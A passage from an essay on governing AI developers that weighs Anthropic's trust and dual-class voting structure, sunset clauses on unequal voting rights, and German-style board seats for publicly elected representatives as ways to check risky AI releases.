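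The main objection is that a structure preventing investors from forcing a release also prevents them from stopping one. Anthropic's founders have most of their wealth in the company, so by the figures above a delay would cost them money too. The trustees have no such stake through the trust, which makes the trust the more important safeguard, but citizens can't elect or dismiss its members. Shareholders and the public must rely on the judgment of a few people, some of whom have not yet taken their seats.

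A time limit on unequal voting rights would reduce this dependence. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, wants companies to end these rights within seven years of listing unless shareholders vote to extend them. Founders could protect a young company but would later have to justify keeping control. For AI companies, though, the most dangerous decisions might come after those seven years, and the investors who took over could be the ones most eager for a release.

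Citizens could also gain a say without owning shares. German law gives employees half of the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, although shareholders' representatives have the deciding vote in a tie. Employees' seats would give less protection if AI left a company with few employees, but a similar law could reserve seats at AI developers for representatives elected by the public.
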